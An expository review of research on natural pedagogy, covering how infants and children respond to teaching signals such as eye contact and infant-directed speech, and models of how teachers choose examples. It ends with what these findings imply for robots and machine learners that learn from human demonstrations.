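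An eye-tracker recorded which toy each infant looked at first after the woman turned. Each infant's score was the number of trials in which they looked first at the right toy, minus the number in which they looked first at the wrong one, divided by the total. An infant who looked first at the right toy four times and the wrong toy twice would score 0.33, and one who looked at random would score about zero.

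The ten infants who had seen the woman look at them scored reliably above zero, while the ten who had seen the cartoon did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013). The cartoon had held their attention just as well. Infants looked at the woman's head for an average of 1.54 seconds while the cartoon covered it, compared with 1.61 seconds while she made eye contact.

In a second experiment, all 20 infants saw the cartoon and heard a voice say "Hello" as it appeared. They followed the woman's gaze when the greeting was in infant-directed speech, but not when the same speaker said it flatly, as if to an adult. This is the stronger result because the pictures were identical and the greetings had the same length and volume. Hernik and Broesch later found the same difference in Vanuatu, where parents and infants interact face to face less often than in Western countries, according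 to Silverstein.

Ostensive cues also grab attention, however, and a cartoon may not hold attention the way a person doing something does. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) therefore tested an action meant to grab attention without addressing anyone. Twenty-two six-month-olds watched videos in which a woman shivered while looking down, made eye contact, nodded or gave no cue, then turned to a toy. The infants followed her gaze about as much after the shivering as after eye contact, and did not follow it when she gave no cue. The researchers concluded that a central part of natural pedagogy was false.

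Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, replied with ten criticisms. Three of them matter most here:

- Every infant saw every version, so eye contact in one video could have affected how an infant responded to shivering in the next. Senju and Csibra had shown each infant only one version to avoid this.
- Infants looked at the woman's head for at least a quarter of a second less when she gave no cue, so they may simply have missed the start of her turn.
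- The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, and a formula that roughly doubled the size of the effects.

The statistical criticism is correct but doesn't separate the two explanations. With a two-tailed test, p would be 0.044 for eye contact and 0.054 for shivering, so only eye contact would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But with the formula Csibra and colleagues recommend, the effect sizes are 0.46 for eye contact and 0.44 for shivering, which are too close to suggest that infants responded differently to the two.

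Gredebäck and colleagues addressed the first criticism in 2018 by testing 94 six-month-olds and showing each infant only one kind of video. Silverstein reports that infants followed the actor's gaze in all three conditions, including one with no ostensive cue. Silverstein suggests that earlier studies missed this because they were too small to detect a weak tendency, which is plausible given that they had ten infants in a group.

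Six-month-olds therefore do not need an ostensive cue to follow someone's gaze. A weaker version of the second claim, that the cues make infants more likely to follow it, is still plausible. The disagreement is then about why the cues would have this effect. Csibra and colleagues object that "attention" explains nothing if the only sign of it is that infants followed the gaze. The objection is fair, and arousal may be one way to meet it, since researchers can measure arousal separately from gaze following. *Gaze following*, a review covering humans and other species, cites evidence that arousal makes infants more likely to follow gaze.

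### Remembering what an object is or where it was

Natural pedagogy predicts that an infant who expects to learn something general should remember what an object looks like, even if it forgets where the object was. The object's appearance, unlike its position that day, will help the infant recognise others of its kind. Heightened attention alone should instead help the infant remember everything about the scene.

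Yoon, Johnson and Csibra tested this with nine-month-olds in *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* (2008). In some videos, a woman looked at the infant, said "Hey baby!" in infant-directed speech and pointed to an unfamiliar object. In others, she looked only at the object, said "What's this?" in an ordinary voice and reached for it without success. Screens then hid the scene for a few seconds. When they opened, the object was unchanged, had moved to a new place, or had been replaced by a different object in the same place.

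After the woman had addressed them, infants looked longer when the object was different, but after she had ignored them, they looked longer when it had moved. Yoon and colleagues treated longer looking as a sign of surprise and inferred that communication had led infants to remember the object's identity at the expense of its location. More attention alone could not easily explain both better memory for identity and worse memory for location.

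Later experiments have not reproduced the full pattern. In *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants*, Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura (2016) tested 28 Japanese infants with a live experimenter, who said the same words each time and either made eye contact or looked above the infant's head. With eye contact, 20 of the 28 infants looked longest at a different object. Without it, 15 did, and the other 13 looked longest at a moved one. Infants seemed to remember the object's identity either way, and the main effect of eye contact was that they no longer seemed to remember its location. Okumura and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this was because infants expected to be taught or because eye contact aroused them.

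*Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants* (2019), by Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues, reports two attempts to repeat the original experiment with new videos. In the first, infants' first looks were longer when the object was different, whether or not the woman had addressed them. The researchers then learned from Csibra that the screens in the original experiment had hidden the object for three seconds, not five as the published paper had stated. They used three seconds in the second attempt, but infants' looking showed no sign that they remembered either property. The data from this attempt were about four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

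| Experiment | What infants seemed to remember after eye contact or communication | What they seemed to remember without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Identity | Location |
| Okumura and colleagues | Identity | Identity and location |
| Silverstein and colleagues, first attempt | Identity | Identity |
| Silverstein and colleagues, second attempt | Neither | Neither |

The failed replications also have weaknesses. The second attempt began with 79 infants, but the researchers could use data from only 24, mostly because the others had looked away while the screens were closed or had become fussy. Each of the 24 saw each combination of scene and outcome once. If the true effect is smaller than the one Yoon and colleagues reported, this experiment could have missed it. But the original study had just as few infants, and the theory gives no reason why small changes to a video should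 make the effect disappear.

Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, found part of the effect again, but their results raise a new problem for natural pedagogy. Thirty-six German infants watched an adult who looked either at them or to the side before and after looking at an object. Eye contact increased the extra time infants spent looking at a different object compared with an unchanged one, but made no difference to how they responded when the object moved. Another 36 infants watched two adults who either did or did not look at each other, and who never looked at the infant. The results followed the same pattern. If eye contact between two strangers has this effect, the effect cannot depend on the infant being addressed.

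Michel and Thiele (2025), in *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, review two decades of studies that use a simpler measure. An infant sees an object, often while someone looks at it, and later sees it next to a new one. Infants who remember the first object tend to look longer at the new one. In studies by Cleveland, Striano and colleagues, eye contact had no reliable effect at four and five months, improved memory at seven and nine months, had no reliable effect at 14 months and improved memory again at 18 months. A different study of infants aged nine to ten months combined eye contact, infant-directed speech and the infant's name, and found no benefit. It is hard to think of a developmental reason for this pattern, and differences in method, or chance, may explain some of it.

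The same review contains better evidence that eyes are special to infants. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a block turn towards or away from an object. The direction affected their later brain responses to the object if the block had simple eyes drawn on it, but not if it had a checkerboard pattern. In another experiment, 12-month-olds showed signs of remembering an object that a person had looked at, but not one that a robot had looked at. Both results could come from months of seeing faces as easily as from an inborn expectation of teaching.

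### Learning something general

Remembering what an object looks like helps an infant recognise others of its kind, but it is not a belief about the kind. In a 2007 study that Silverstein describes, Gergely and colleagues tested more directly what infants generalise. Fourteen-month-olds watched two adults who communicated with them and reacted to two objects. One adult always showed pleasure at the first object and displeasure at the second, and the other adult did the reverse. An infant who thought these reactions reflected personal tastes should be surprised when either adult changed her mind.

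In a study by Gergely and colleagues, two adults reacted to two objects in opposite ways. Some infants saw one adult three times as often as the other, so they saw one object get mostly pleased reactions and the other get mostly displeased ones. These infants later looked longer when an object got the reaction it had received less often, whichever adult gave it. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had taken the reactions as information about the objects, which anyone could use, rather than about the adults.

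As Silverstein notes, the study had no comparison group in which the adults ignored the infants, so it can't show that communication was responsible. Infants might also have kept a rough count of how often each object went with a smile. Because the objects were the same throughout, the study doesn't show that infants would expect a new object of the same kind to be pleasant too.

Topál and colleagues ran a well-known hiding game with and without communication. An adult hides a toy in box A several times, then hides it in box B in full view. Infants of about ten months often keep searching in A. They made this mistake less often when the adult had not looked at or spoken to them. Topál and colleagues suggested that communication leads infants to learn a general rule, "toys are in A", from what is only a game. Other researchers reproduced the results with a model that learns no such rule. In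 their model, the adult's social signals distract the infant from where the toy goes.

Dogs make the same mistake. In *Do ostensive verbal signals have a unique importance when communicating with dogs?*, Dobos, Lugosi and Pongrácz (2025) hid food or a toy from 75 dogs, twice in place A, twice in place B, then once more in A. The experimenter either called the dog by name in an encouraging voice or recited a poem in a neutral one. Almost all the dogs went to the right place in the first two trials. In the third, when the hiding place first changed, dogs from breeds that work closely with people, such as herding dogs, performed at chance level if they had heard the encouraging voice, but not if they had heard the poem. Dogs from independent breeds, such as terriers and sled dogs, performed at chance level with either voice.

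This result weakens the hiding game as evidence for a human adaptation for learning from teachers, but it does not rule one out, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to respond to human signals. Dobos and colleagues think the herding dogs may have learned a rule from the encouraging voice, while the independent dogs may have lost interest and gone back to where they had last found the reward. An infant's search in the wrong box could have either cause.

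Silverstein tested a further prediction. If children assume that what adults deliberately teach them is knowledge their culture values, they should prefer to pass it on. In two experiments, two-year-olds instead tended to show another person whichever action was simpler, whether or not an adult had taught it to them. An earlier study had found that two-year-olds preferred to pass on actions they had learned with ostensive cues, so the question is open. This claim has the weakest support of the theory's three, though it most clearly distinguishes natural pedagogy from other theories.

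### Whether infants could learn to read the signals

Heyes accepts that infants respond to eye contact, infant-directed speech and turn-taking, but not that these responses evolved for teaching. On her account, which she calls cultural pedagogy, infants inherit general tendencies to bond with people and to learn from them. They become good pupils through ordinary learning, because they grow up among adults who make it worthwhile to pay attention. A baby who finds that interesting things tend to appear where her mother is looking will learn to look there, whether or not she thinks her mother is showing her anything.

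A robot has learned to follow gaze in this way. Silverstein describes how Nagai and colleagues (2006) gave one a camera and a simple neural network, with no built-in knowledge of faces or communication. A person held up an object and looked at it. The network used the camera image to produce a command that turned the robot's head. The program randomly changed the network's connections only if the object did not end up in the centre of the robot's view. After training, the robot could follow the person's gaze in images it had not seen before. It learned to follow gaze from side to side before up and down. Silverstein then tested infants aged 6, 12 and 18 months and found evidence that they learn in the same order.

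The robot shows that gaze following can be learned, and the infant study makes it more likely that infants do learn it. Neither result rules out some innate tendency to follow gaze. Infants with blind parents also come to follow gaze, although Silverstein points out that they could learn it from other adults.

The influence of ostensive cues also seems to fade with age. *The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) cites a study in which 20-month-olds followed gaze equally often with and without eye contact, and another in which two-year-olds imitated an adult just as much when she wasn't interacting with them. Ishikawa and Itakura suggest that young infants need help to know what is worth attending to, and that older children have learned that other people are usually worth attending to. This pattern fits Heyes's account well, but it could also come from an inborn bias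 that matters most at the start of life and then gives way to experience.

The evidence supports natural pedagogy only as a set of useful tendencies. Ostensive cues attract infants, often make them more likely to follow someone's gaze, and may affect what they remember about an object. The evidence doesn't show that infants need these cues to learn from others, or that they treat whatever follows them as general knowledge. The head-touch study fits this modest view, since many infants copied the adult even when she had ignored them.

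### What a teaching signal could tell a machine

A machine could use a teacher's signals to decide when a demonstration begins, which parts of it matter and how widely to apply it. These uses depend on whether people behave differently when they are teaching, not on how infants came to respond to the signals.

A household robot whose camera runs all day will have difficulty telling when a demonstration begins, because most of what it sees is not meant for it. Suppose that one in five of its owner's activities is a demonstration, and that the owner looks at the robot and says "watch" before 90% of demonstrations but also before 10% of other activities. When the robot notices this signal, the probability that a demonstration is coming rises from 0.2 to 0.69, by Bayes' rule. If the owner gave the same signal before half of all other activities, the probability would rise only to 0.31. The robot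 can learn these rates from experience, without built-in knowledge of what eye contact means.

Signals can also mark boundaries within a demonstration. Ishikawa and Itakura describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds imitated a sequence of actions better when an adult used ostensive signals to divide it up. A robot learning to make sandwiches would similarly benefit from knowing that opening the jar is one step and spreading the peanut butter is another.

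A machine could find the parts of a demonstration that matter by following the teacher's gaze, as Nagai's robot did, or by looking for a pointing hand. Engineers could then give those parts more weight in training. In behavioural cloning, for example, they could weight errors five times as heavily at moments when the teacher is pointing. The system would not learn why those moments are important, but it would be less likely to make mistakes in them.

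### Exaggerated movements

Teachers also signal through movement. Adults exaggerate and repeat their movements when they show something to an infant, which psychologists call motionese. Ishikawa and Itakura report that motionese draws infants' attention to an action and can help them learn it. They suggest that this learning may work from the bottom up, meaning that the movement is hard to ignore and the infant need not recognise it as teaching. The pauses that Gärdenfors describes suggest that motionese could also help a machine find boundaries.

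A robot could detect motionese by comparing a person's movements with that same person's ordinary ones, because some people always make large movements. Suppose a person normally moves her hand about 44 centimetres to put a cup on a shelf 40 centimetres away, which is 1.1 times the shortest distance. If her hand travels 60 centimetres in a high arc, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio well above her usual one, a long pause or a second repetition would each be some evidence that she is showing the action to someone.

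The exaggeration is not part of the task, but a cloned policy would reproduce it, along with the pauses, and put every cup away in a high arc. A learner that expects the demonstrator to move efficiently would look for an obstacle under the arc, or infer that cups should be lifted high. Both learners mistake a signal about the action for part of the action. A learner needs some way to separate the two, such as comparing the demonstration with how the same person performs the task when nobody is watching.

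### Deciding how widely to apply a demonstration

A teaching signal could also affect how far a machine generalises. Someone who puts a blue mug on a coaster might be following a rule about mugs, or might just want that mug there. A system such as Rational Inverse Reasoning can write a program for either goal, and one demonstration fits both equally well. Suppose the two goals are equally likely at first, and people signal to the robot in 80% of cases when demonstrating a rule but in 20% when just moving a mug. The signal would then raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.8.

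Engineers can measure those percentages by asking people to teach a robot some general rules and some one-off tasks, and counting how often the signals accompany each. They should not borrow the figures from research on infants, because the evidence that infants generalise from such signals is weak. If people look at the robot just as often in both cases, its designers should not treat eye contact as a sign of generality, even if infants do. A teacher's choice of examples may be a better guide to how far a lesson extends than how she looks at the learner.

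Machines have an advantage over infants here because engineers can choose the signal. A robot can ask its teacher to press a button at the start of a demonstration, or to say "always" when a rule applies everywhere. Even for children, the signal may not have to be natural. Szufnarowska and colleagues cite a study in which lighting up an object sometimes helped preschoolers learn its name more than pointing at it did, although the adult was also looking at the children. Natural signals are most useful when teachers are untrained or forget to press the button.

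People may signal differently to machines than to infants, and differently from one another. Thiele and colleagues point out that cultures differ widely in how often adults address children directly and how much they expect children to learn by watching. A robot that waited for eye contact might learn a lot in one home and very little in another, even if both families were happy for it to learn from them. It would be safer for the robot to treat a signal as evidence of teaching, but not to assume that there is nothing to learn when a signal is absent.

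The training data must also record these signals. When a person operates a robot arm remotely, the robot's camera usually faces the task, not the operator, so the recording keeps the operator's pauses and exaggerated movements but loses any glance or word of explanation. Video from a body-worn camera has a similar gap. Shoba Kirubakaran's camera could not have recorded her eyes, so a system trained on her footage could not have used her gaze as a signal even if she had been trying to teach.

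## Learning from examples that a teacher has chosen

A body-worn camera records what the wearer chose to demonstrate, and therefore what she left out, though it misses her glances. If she knows the task and wants the learner to get it right, both what she showed and what she left out are evidence about the task.

Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, illustrate this with a newcomer looking for the best coffee in Paris. The newcomer sees three people do much the same thing, each buying a cup at a different café. The first is a tourist, who probably walked into the nearest café. The second is a neighbour, who knows the area but may have been in a hurry. The third is another neighbour, who catches the newcomer's eye and nods at her cup. She also knows the area and is trying to tell the newcomer something, so her café is the best bet.

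The way examples are chosen, which psychologists call sampling, affects what a learner should conclude from them. Suppose someone is explaining the word "cat". In weak sampling, she points at any object in the room, perhaps a desk, and says whether it is a cat. In strong sampling, she points at any cat. In pedagogical sampling, she chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion. She might point to a tabby, a Siamese and a hairless cat, so that the learner doesn't think the word means "tabby".

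### Two linked equations

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe pedagogical sampling with one equation for the teacher and one for the learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is the hypothesis that the teacher knows to be true, and d is the example or set of examples she shows. In the first equation, the teacher is more likely to show d the more it would make the learner believe h. The second equation is Bayes' rule, where P(h) is the learner's belief in h before seeing d.

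The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. If α is 0, she picks at random from the examples that fit h. If α is 1, she is twice as likely to pick one example as another if it would leave the learner twice as confident in h. If α is very large, she almost always picks the example that would leave the learner most confident in h.

The two equations depend on each other, because the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, and the learner's conclusion depends on how the teacher chooses. Shafto and colleagues solve them iteratively, starting with someone who picks examples at random and calculating what a learner would conclude. They then calculate what a teacher would show that learner, what a learner who knows this would conclude, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

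### A worked example

Suppose a toy either only squeaks (h1) or squeaks and lights up (h2), and a child thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. An adult makes the toy squeak and does nothing else.

If the toy only squeaks, the squeak is all that anyone could show. If it also lights up, suppose that a casual user would stop after the squeak half the time and use both functions the other half. A child who takes the adult for a casual user should conclude:

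P(h1 | squeak alone) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose that the adult is a teacher and the toy does light up. If she shows only the squeak, the child will believe in the light with probability 1/3. If she shows both functions, the child will be certain of it. With α at 1, she chooses between these options in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so she shows the squeak alone with probability 1/4. A child who knows that she is teaching should use 1/4 in place of the casual user's 1/2:

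P(h1 | squeak alone) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 4/5

An omission is stronger evidence when the teacher is more careful. With α at 2, she would leave out the light only one time in ten, and the child's belief that the toy only squeaks would rise to 0.91. With α at 3, that belief would rise to 0.97, and it approaches 1 as α grows.

More rounds of reasoning have a similar effect. With α still at 1, a second round raises the child's belief that there is no light from 4/5 to 6/7, and a third raises it to 8/9. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the child becomes certain. That is too confident for everyday life, where teachers forget things, so the number of rounds matters.

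If the adult had made the toy squeak by accident, the child's belief about the light should stay at 1/2, because the accident is equally likely with either toy. Shafto and colleagues make the same point in *Learning from others* about someone who squeaks the toy because he loves squeaking, since his goal explains why he ignored everything else.

### What preschoolers do after a lesson

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested whether children treat a teacher's omissions as evidence. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four functions that were hard to spot. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes and a pair of tubes hid a mirror. They tested 85 children aged four to six at a science museum.

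In the first group, which had 25 children, the adult told each child "I'm going to show you how my toy works", pulled the squeaking tube twice and stayed until the lesson was over. The other three groups had 20 children each. In the second group, the adult gave the same lesson but broke off right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the third, she said she had just found the toy and seemed to make it squeak by accident. In the fourth, she only looked at the toy. In all four groups, she then told the child to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

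| What the adult did | Play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Showed nothing | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had a complete lesson explored less and found fewer of the other functions. The most useful comparison is with the group whose lesson broke off, because those children got the same words and eye contact but had reason to think the adult might have shown them more. The evidence from this comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, though, because the researchers tested the taught group against the other three groups combined. A significant result therefore does not show that the taught group differed from each of them.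 In the first minute of play, the taught children tried 3.16 kinds of action and those whose lesson broke off tried 3.75, a small gap.

A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether it matters whom the adult is teaching. A teacher chooses examples to suit her pupil. A child who overhears a lesson can therefore learn from what the teacher leaves out if the pupil knows about as much as the child does, but not if the pupil may already know what was left out.

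| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult taught the child | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| Adult taught another child nearby | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Adult taught the child's parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| Adult squeaked the toy for her own pleasure | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children explored less after a lesson given to another child than after the same lesson given to a parent. They might have paid less attention to the lesson given to the parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they note that children learned to work the squeaker equally well in both cases.

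Together, the experiments suggest that by preschool age, ostensive cues don't determine whether children treat a demonstration as teaching. Children explored widely after a lesson full of such cues if it broke off, and explored little after a lesson in which the adult addressed someone else. This does not contradict Csibra and Gergely's theory, which is about infants, whereas preschoolers have had years to learn what lessons are like.

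In *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 77 two-year-olds in the United States. They found that these children also explored less after a lesson than after an interrupted demonstration, an accidental demonstration or no demonstration.

### Infants and the way someone draws a sample

To reason about a teacher's choices, a learner needs some idea that how people pick things affects what they get. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested whether infants of about 15 months have this idea.

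An infant looked through the clear front of a box of blue and yellow balls. An adult took out some blue balls, one at a time, and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which did not squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it. Infants should be more likely to squeeze it if they thought that all the balls squeaked than if they thought that only the blue ones did.

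If three-quarters of the balls are blue, anyone reaching in might well take out three blue ones. If three-quarters are yellow, three blue balls in a row suggest that the adult is picking them out for a reason, possibly because they squeak. The researchers' model quantifies this inference. If all the balls squeak, the chance of three blue balls from the mostly yellow box is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. If only blue balls squeak, the chance is 1/64 when she picks at random and 1 when she picks out squeaky balls. If the infant thinks these two ways of picking are equally likely, the average is about 0.51, which makes three blue balls 32.5 times as probable if only blue balls squeak as if all the balls do.

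| What the infant saw | How many times as probable if only blue balls squeak | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue balls taken from a mostly blue box | 1.7 | 80% |
| One blue ball taken from a mostly yellow box | 2.5 | 82% |
| Two blue balls taken from a mostly yellow box | 8.5 | 47% |
| Three blue balls taken from a mostly yellow box | 32.5 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
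| Three blue balls shaken out of a mostly yellow box | 1 | 76% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the infants in both saw the same box and the same three balls. When the adult shook the box and the balls fell out, she could not have been choosing them, and most infants squeezed the yellow ball. Excitement from the shaking doesn't explain this, because another group saw a yellow ball fall out of a mostly blue box and squeezed it no more often than infants whose adult had handed it over. The number of squeaks doesn't explain the results either. When the adult took a single blue ball from the mostly yellow box and squeezed it six times, 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow one.

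The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with how often infants squeezed the ball across eight conditions. A version in which infants always assume that the adult is picking out squeaky balls did nearly as well, at 0.92, so the study can't show whether infants work out how someone is choosing or simply assume it. It also doesn't show that infants thought the adult was teaching, because an adult who wanted squeaky balls for herself would have made the same choices.

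Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the researchers chose arbitrarily which possibilities to assume the infants were considering. For example, an infant might also wonder how the adult picked the yellow ball, and an infant who thought the adult was still picking out squeaky balls should expect the yellow one to squeak too. Davis and Marcus count more than 7,560 models that they consider as reasonable as the published one. The 0.97 is therefore much weaker evidence for a particular calculation, but the objection doesn't affect the observed difference between taking balls out and shaking them out.

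Other studies also provide evidence of this basic ability, but it has limits. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* cites many earlier experiments in which infants' looking, crawling or searching reflected which samples were likely, though infants have more trouble when only one object leaves the container. Who does the choosing may also matter. In *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, 18-month-olds' pupils did not respond differently to likely and unlikely choices by non-human agents, perhaps because the infants did not think such agents could have preferences.

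### Testing the equations with adults

Shafto and colleagues tested both equations on adults in three experiments and kept α at 1 throughout so that they could not adjust it to fit the results.

In the first experiment, 73 students played a game about a hidden rectangle. Teachers saw the rectangle and marked points to help someone else find it. The model predicts that they will mark opposite corners, because two points in the middle would fit many rectangles. After the researchers adjusted for area, 87% of the points that teachers placed inside the rectangle were in its corners. Almost all the points they placed outside it were close to its edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew a rectangle with those points near its corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

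The second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people were told about their source. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 cards with lines on them and chose three to teach someone how long the lines tended to be. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged which other lines belonged to the set. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the cards and the other half that the cards were random. Whichever cards they saw, people who believed a teacher had chosen them accepted a narrower range of lengths, apparently because they reasoned that a teacher would have shown them the extremes.

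The third experiment asked 86 students to teach or learn how three variables affected one another. Teachers chose which variables to switch on, and their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners fit the model less well. Those who had not taught first showed two of the four patterns it predicted, while those who had taught first showed all four. Similarly, in the first experiment, learners who had not taught first showed two of the three predicted patterns, and those who had taught first showed all three.

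The equations therefore describe teachers better than they describe learners. It is also unclear how much a learner's conclusions depend on who chose the examples. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank tried five times to repeat a 2007 study by Xu and Tenenbaum. In that study, people learned a new word from three examples, and they interpreted it more narrowly when a teacher picked all three than when they picked two themselves. The original difference among 14 adults was 1.49 standard deviations, but with so few people the true value could have been almost anything between 0 and 3. In the first repeat, with 195 adults, the difference was 0.17. Across all five repeats, Lewis and Frank still found an effect, but a much smaller one.

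### Calculation or rule of thumb

Shafto and colleagues use equations to specify what people should conclude, but do not claim that people work through the rounds of reasoning in their heads. People may reach the same conclusions another way. The benefit of teaching first suggests that they may remember which examples they chose for which idea, and look for the same pattern when someone teaches them. If people ran the full calculation every time, practice at teaching should make little difference.

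Preschoolers could manage with even less, such as the rule "if someone who knows this toy is showing me how it works, then whatever she doesn't show me isn't there". A child who followed this rule, but dropped it when the adult broke off or was teaching a grown-up, would produce every result in the two experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues. The rule differs from the equations only in predicting that a child's doubt about a second function should switch on or off, rather than grow steadily with the care the teacher takes. These experiments did not vary the teacher's care, so they cannot distinguish the rule from the equations.

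The infant study varied the strength of the evidence, and fewer infants squeezed the yellow ball as the number of blue balls rose from one to two to three. However, the results for two and three balls were not reliably different, and most of the variation came from how many infants never squeezed at all. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea that individual infants weigh evidence by degrees.

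Some findings can be explained without reference to teaching. When six-year-olds in a study by Rhodes and colleagues had to teach someone a fact about dogs, they tended to choose three different breeds over three dalmatians. This fits the equations, but a simple preference for variety would also explain it. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* concludes that adults generalize more broadly from varied examples when they think someone selected the examples for having the property in question. This effect doesn't depend on whether the person was also trying to help.

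### How people choose a single example

In most of these tasks, an example shows part of what the learner has to find, such as one point in a rectangle. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse case, where the learner must find the useful parts within a single whole. For example, a knitter might show a beginner the collar of a sweater to teach the stitch, which the beginner has to pick out from the rest of what she sees.

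The researchers asked 151 people to teach with necklaces of ten beads in two colours. Each teacher saw three short patterns, or motifs, and had to make one necklace that contained them all. Suppose the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. But the first also fits 13 wrong sets of motifs and the second fits 46, so a teacher who follows the model should prefer the first.

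The model matched people's choices better than random selection from the valid necklaces did. It also explained why people made simpler necklaces than random selection would, since simple necklaces usually contain fewer misleading patterns. A rule that only favoured simplicity fitted worse than the model. But people's necklaces were even simpler than the model's. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, in which the motifs appear one after another from the left. The model rated 1000000101 higher, although the motifs are harder to pick out in it. Combining the equations with a preference for motifs that a learner can read from left to right fitted the teachers' choices best.

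Another 295 people tried to recover the motifs without knowing where each necklace came from. They named the most motifs from human teachers' necklaces, fewer from the model's and the fewest from random ones. When they made new necklaces, the model's examples helped them no more than random ones did. The task was hard even with human teachers, and people found only about one motif in three on average.

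Ham and colleagues' results therefore support the first equation but expose a weakness in how researchers usually apply it. The term P_learner(h | d) should describe the learner the teacher has in mind. Researchers usually use an ideal reasoner who considers every way of dividing up the beads, whereas human teachers seem to expect a person who starts at one end. Someone teaching a machine will also choose examples that would help a person, and the machine will misinterpret them if it treats them as chosen to suit its own way of learning.

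### Machines that expect a teacher

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, built a machine learner that uses these equations. They first asked people to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples that did or did not fit. The 39 people whose data they kept often gave pairs of examples that differed in one respect. To teach that a string must be in square brackets, one person gave "[dog]" as fitting and "dog" as not fitting.

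Another teacher gave 01234, 00000 and 58432 as examples of strings that fit the rule "any five digits". These strings also fit "any five characters" and "any number of digits", so a learner that only checks whether each rule fits the examples can't choose between the three. A learner that assumes a teacher chose the examples can reason that someone with "any five characters" in mind would have included a letter, and that someone with "any number of digits" in mind would have varied the length.

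Ouyang and Frank tested both kinds of learner on examples that people had given. At the best settings, the learner that expected a teacher gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, against 0.25 for the other learner. At some settings, including α = 1, expecting a teacher gave no advantage. The test was also easy, because the learners chose among only three rules each time and the researchers had collected examples of people teaching the wrong rules too. With more rules, the amount of computation grows quickly, since the learner must simulate a teacher who is simulating a learner.

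People mislabelled 6.6% of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors would do more harm to a learner that expects its examples to be chosen to help it. If a teacher mistakenly marks "1234A" as fitting the five-digit rule, an ordinary learner has one odd example to explain, but a learner that expects help will suppose that the teacher chose the letter to show that letters are allowed.

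### The same data, selected differently

A dataset can support different conclusions depending on how someone selected it. In the second experiment by Shafto and colleagues, the lines on the cards ranged from 8 to 22 millimetres, with an average of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4. Suppose a teacher picks lines of 8, 14.5 and 22 millimetres to show the whole range. A machine that treats these as a random sample will estimate a standard deviation of 7.0, about twice the true value. A robot would make the same mistake if it learned how full people like their cups from three cups its owner had picked to show the limits, and it would often pour too much or too little.

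Behavioural cloning does not take into account how the examples were chosen. Its loss function is the same whether an operator recorded every attempt in a week or picked the ten most instructive, so the developers have to correct for the selection themselves, which they can do only if someone noted how the examples were picked. The same reasoning also applies to the way a teacher performs each action.

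A machine that does treat omissions as informative faces the problem that Bonawitz and colleagues found in children. Suppose a household robot has learned one function of a coffee machine and could check for a second. It loses 3 points for checking and gains 10 if it finds a second function. If the robot has watched a casual user, the probability of a second function is 1/3 by the earlier calculation, so the average gain is 3.3 points, more than the 3 it loses, and the robot should check. If it has had a lesson, the probability is 1/5, so the average gain is only 2 points and the robot should not check.

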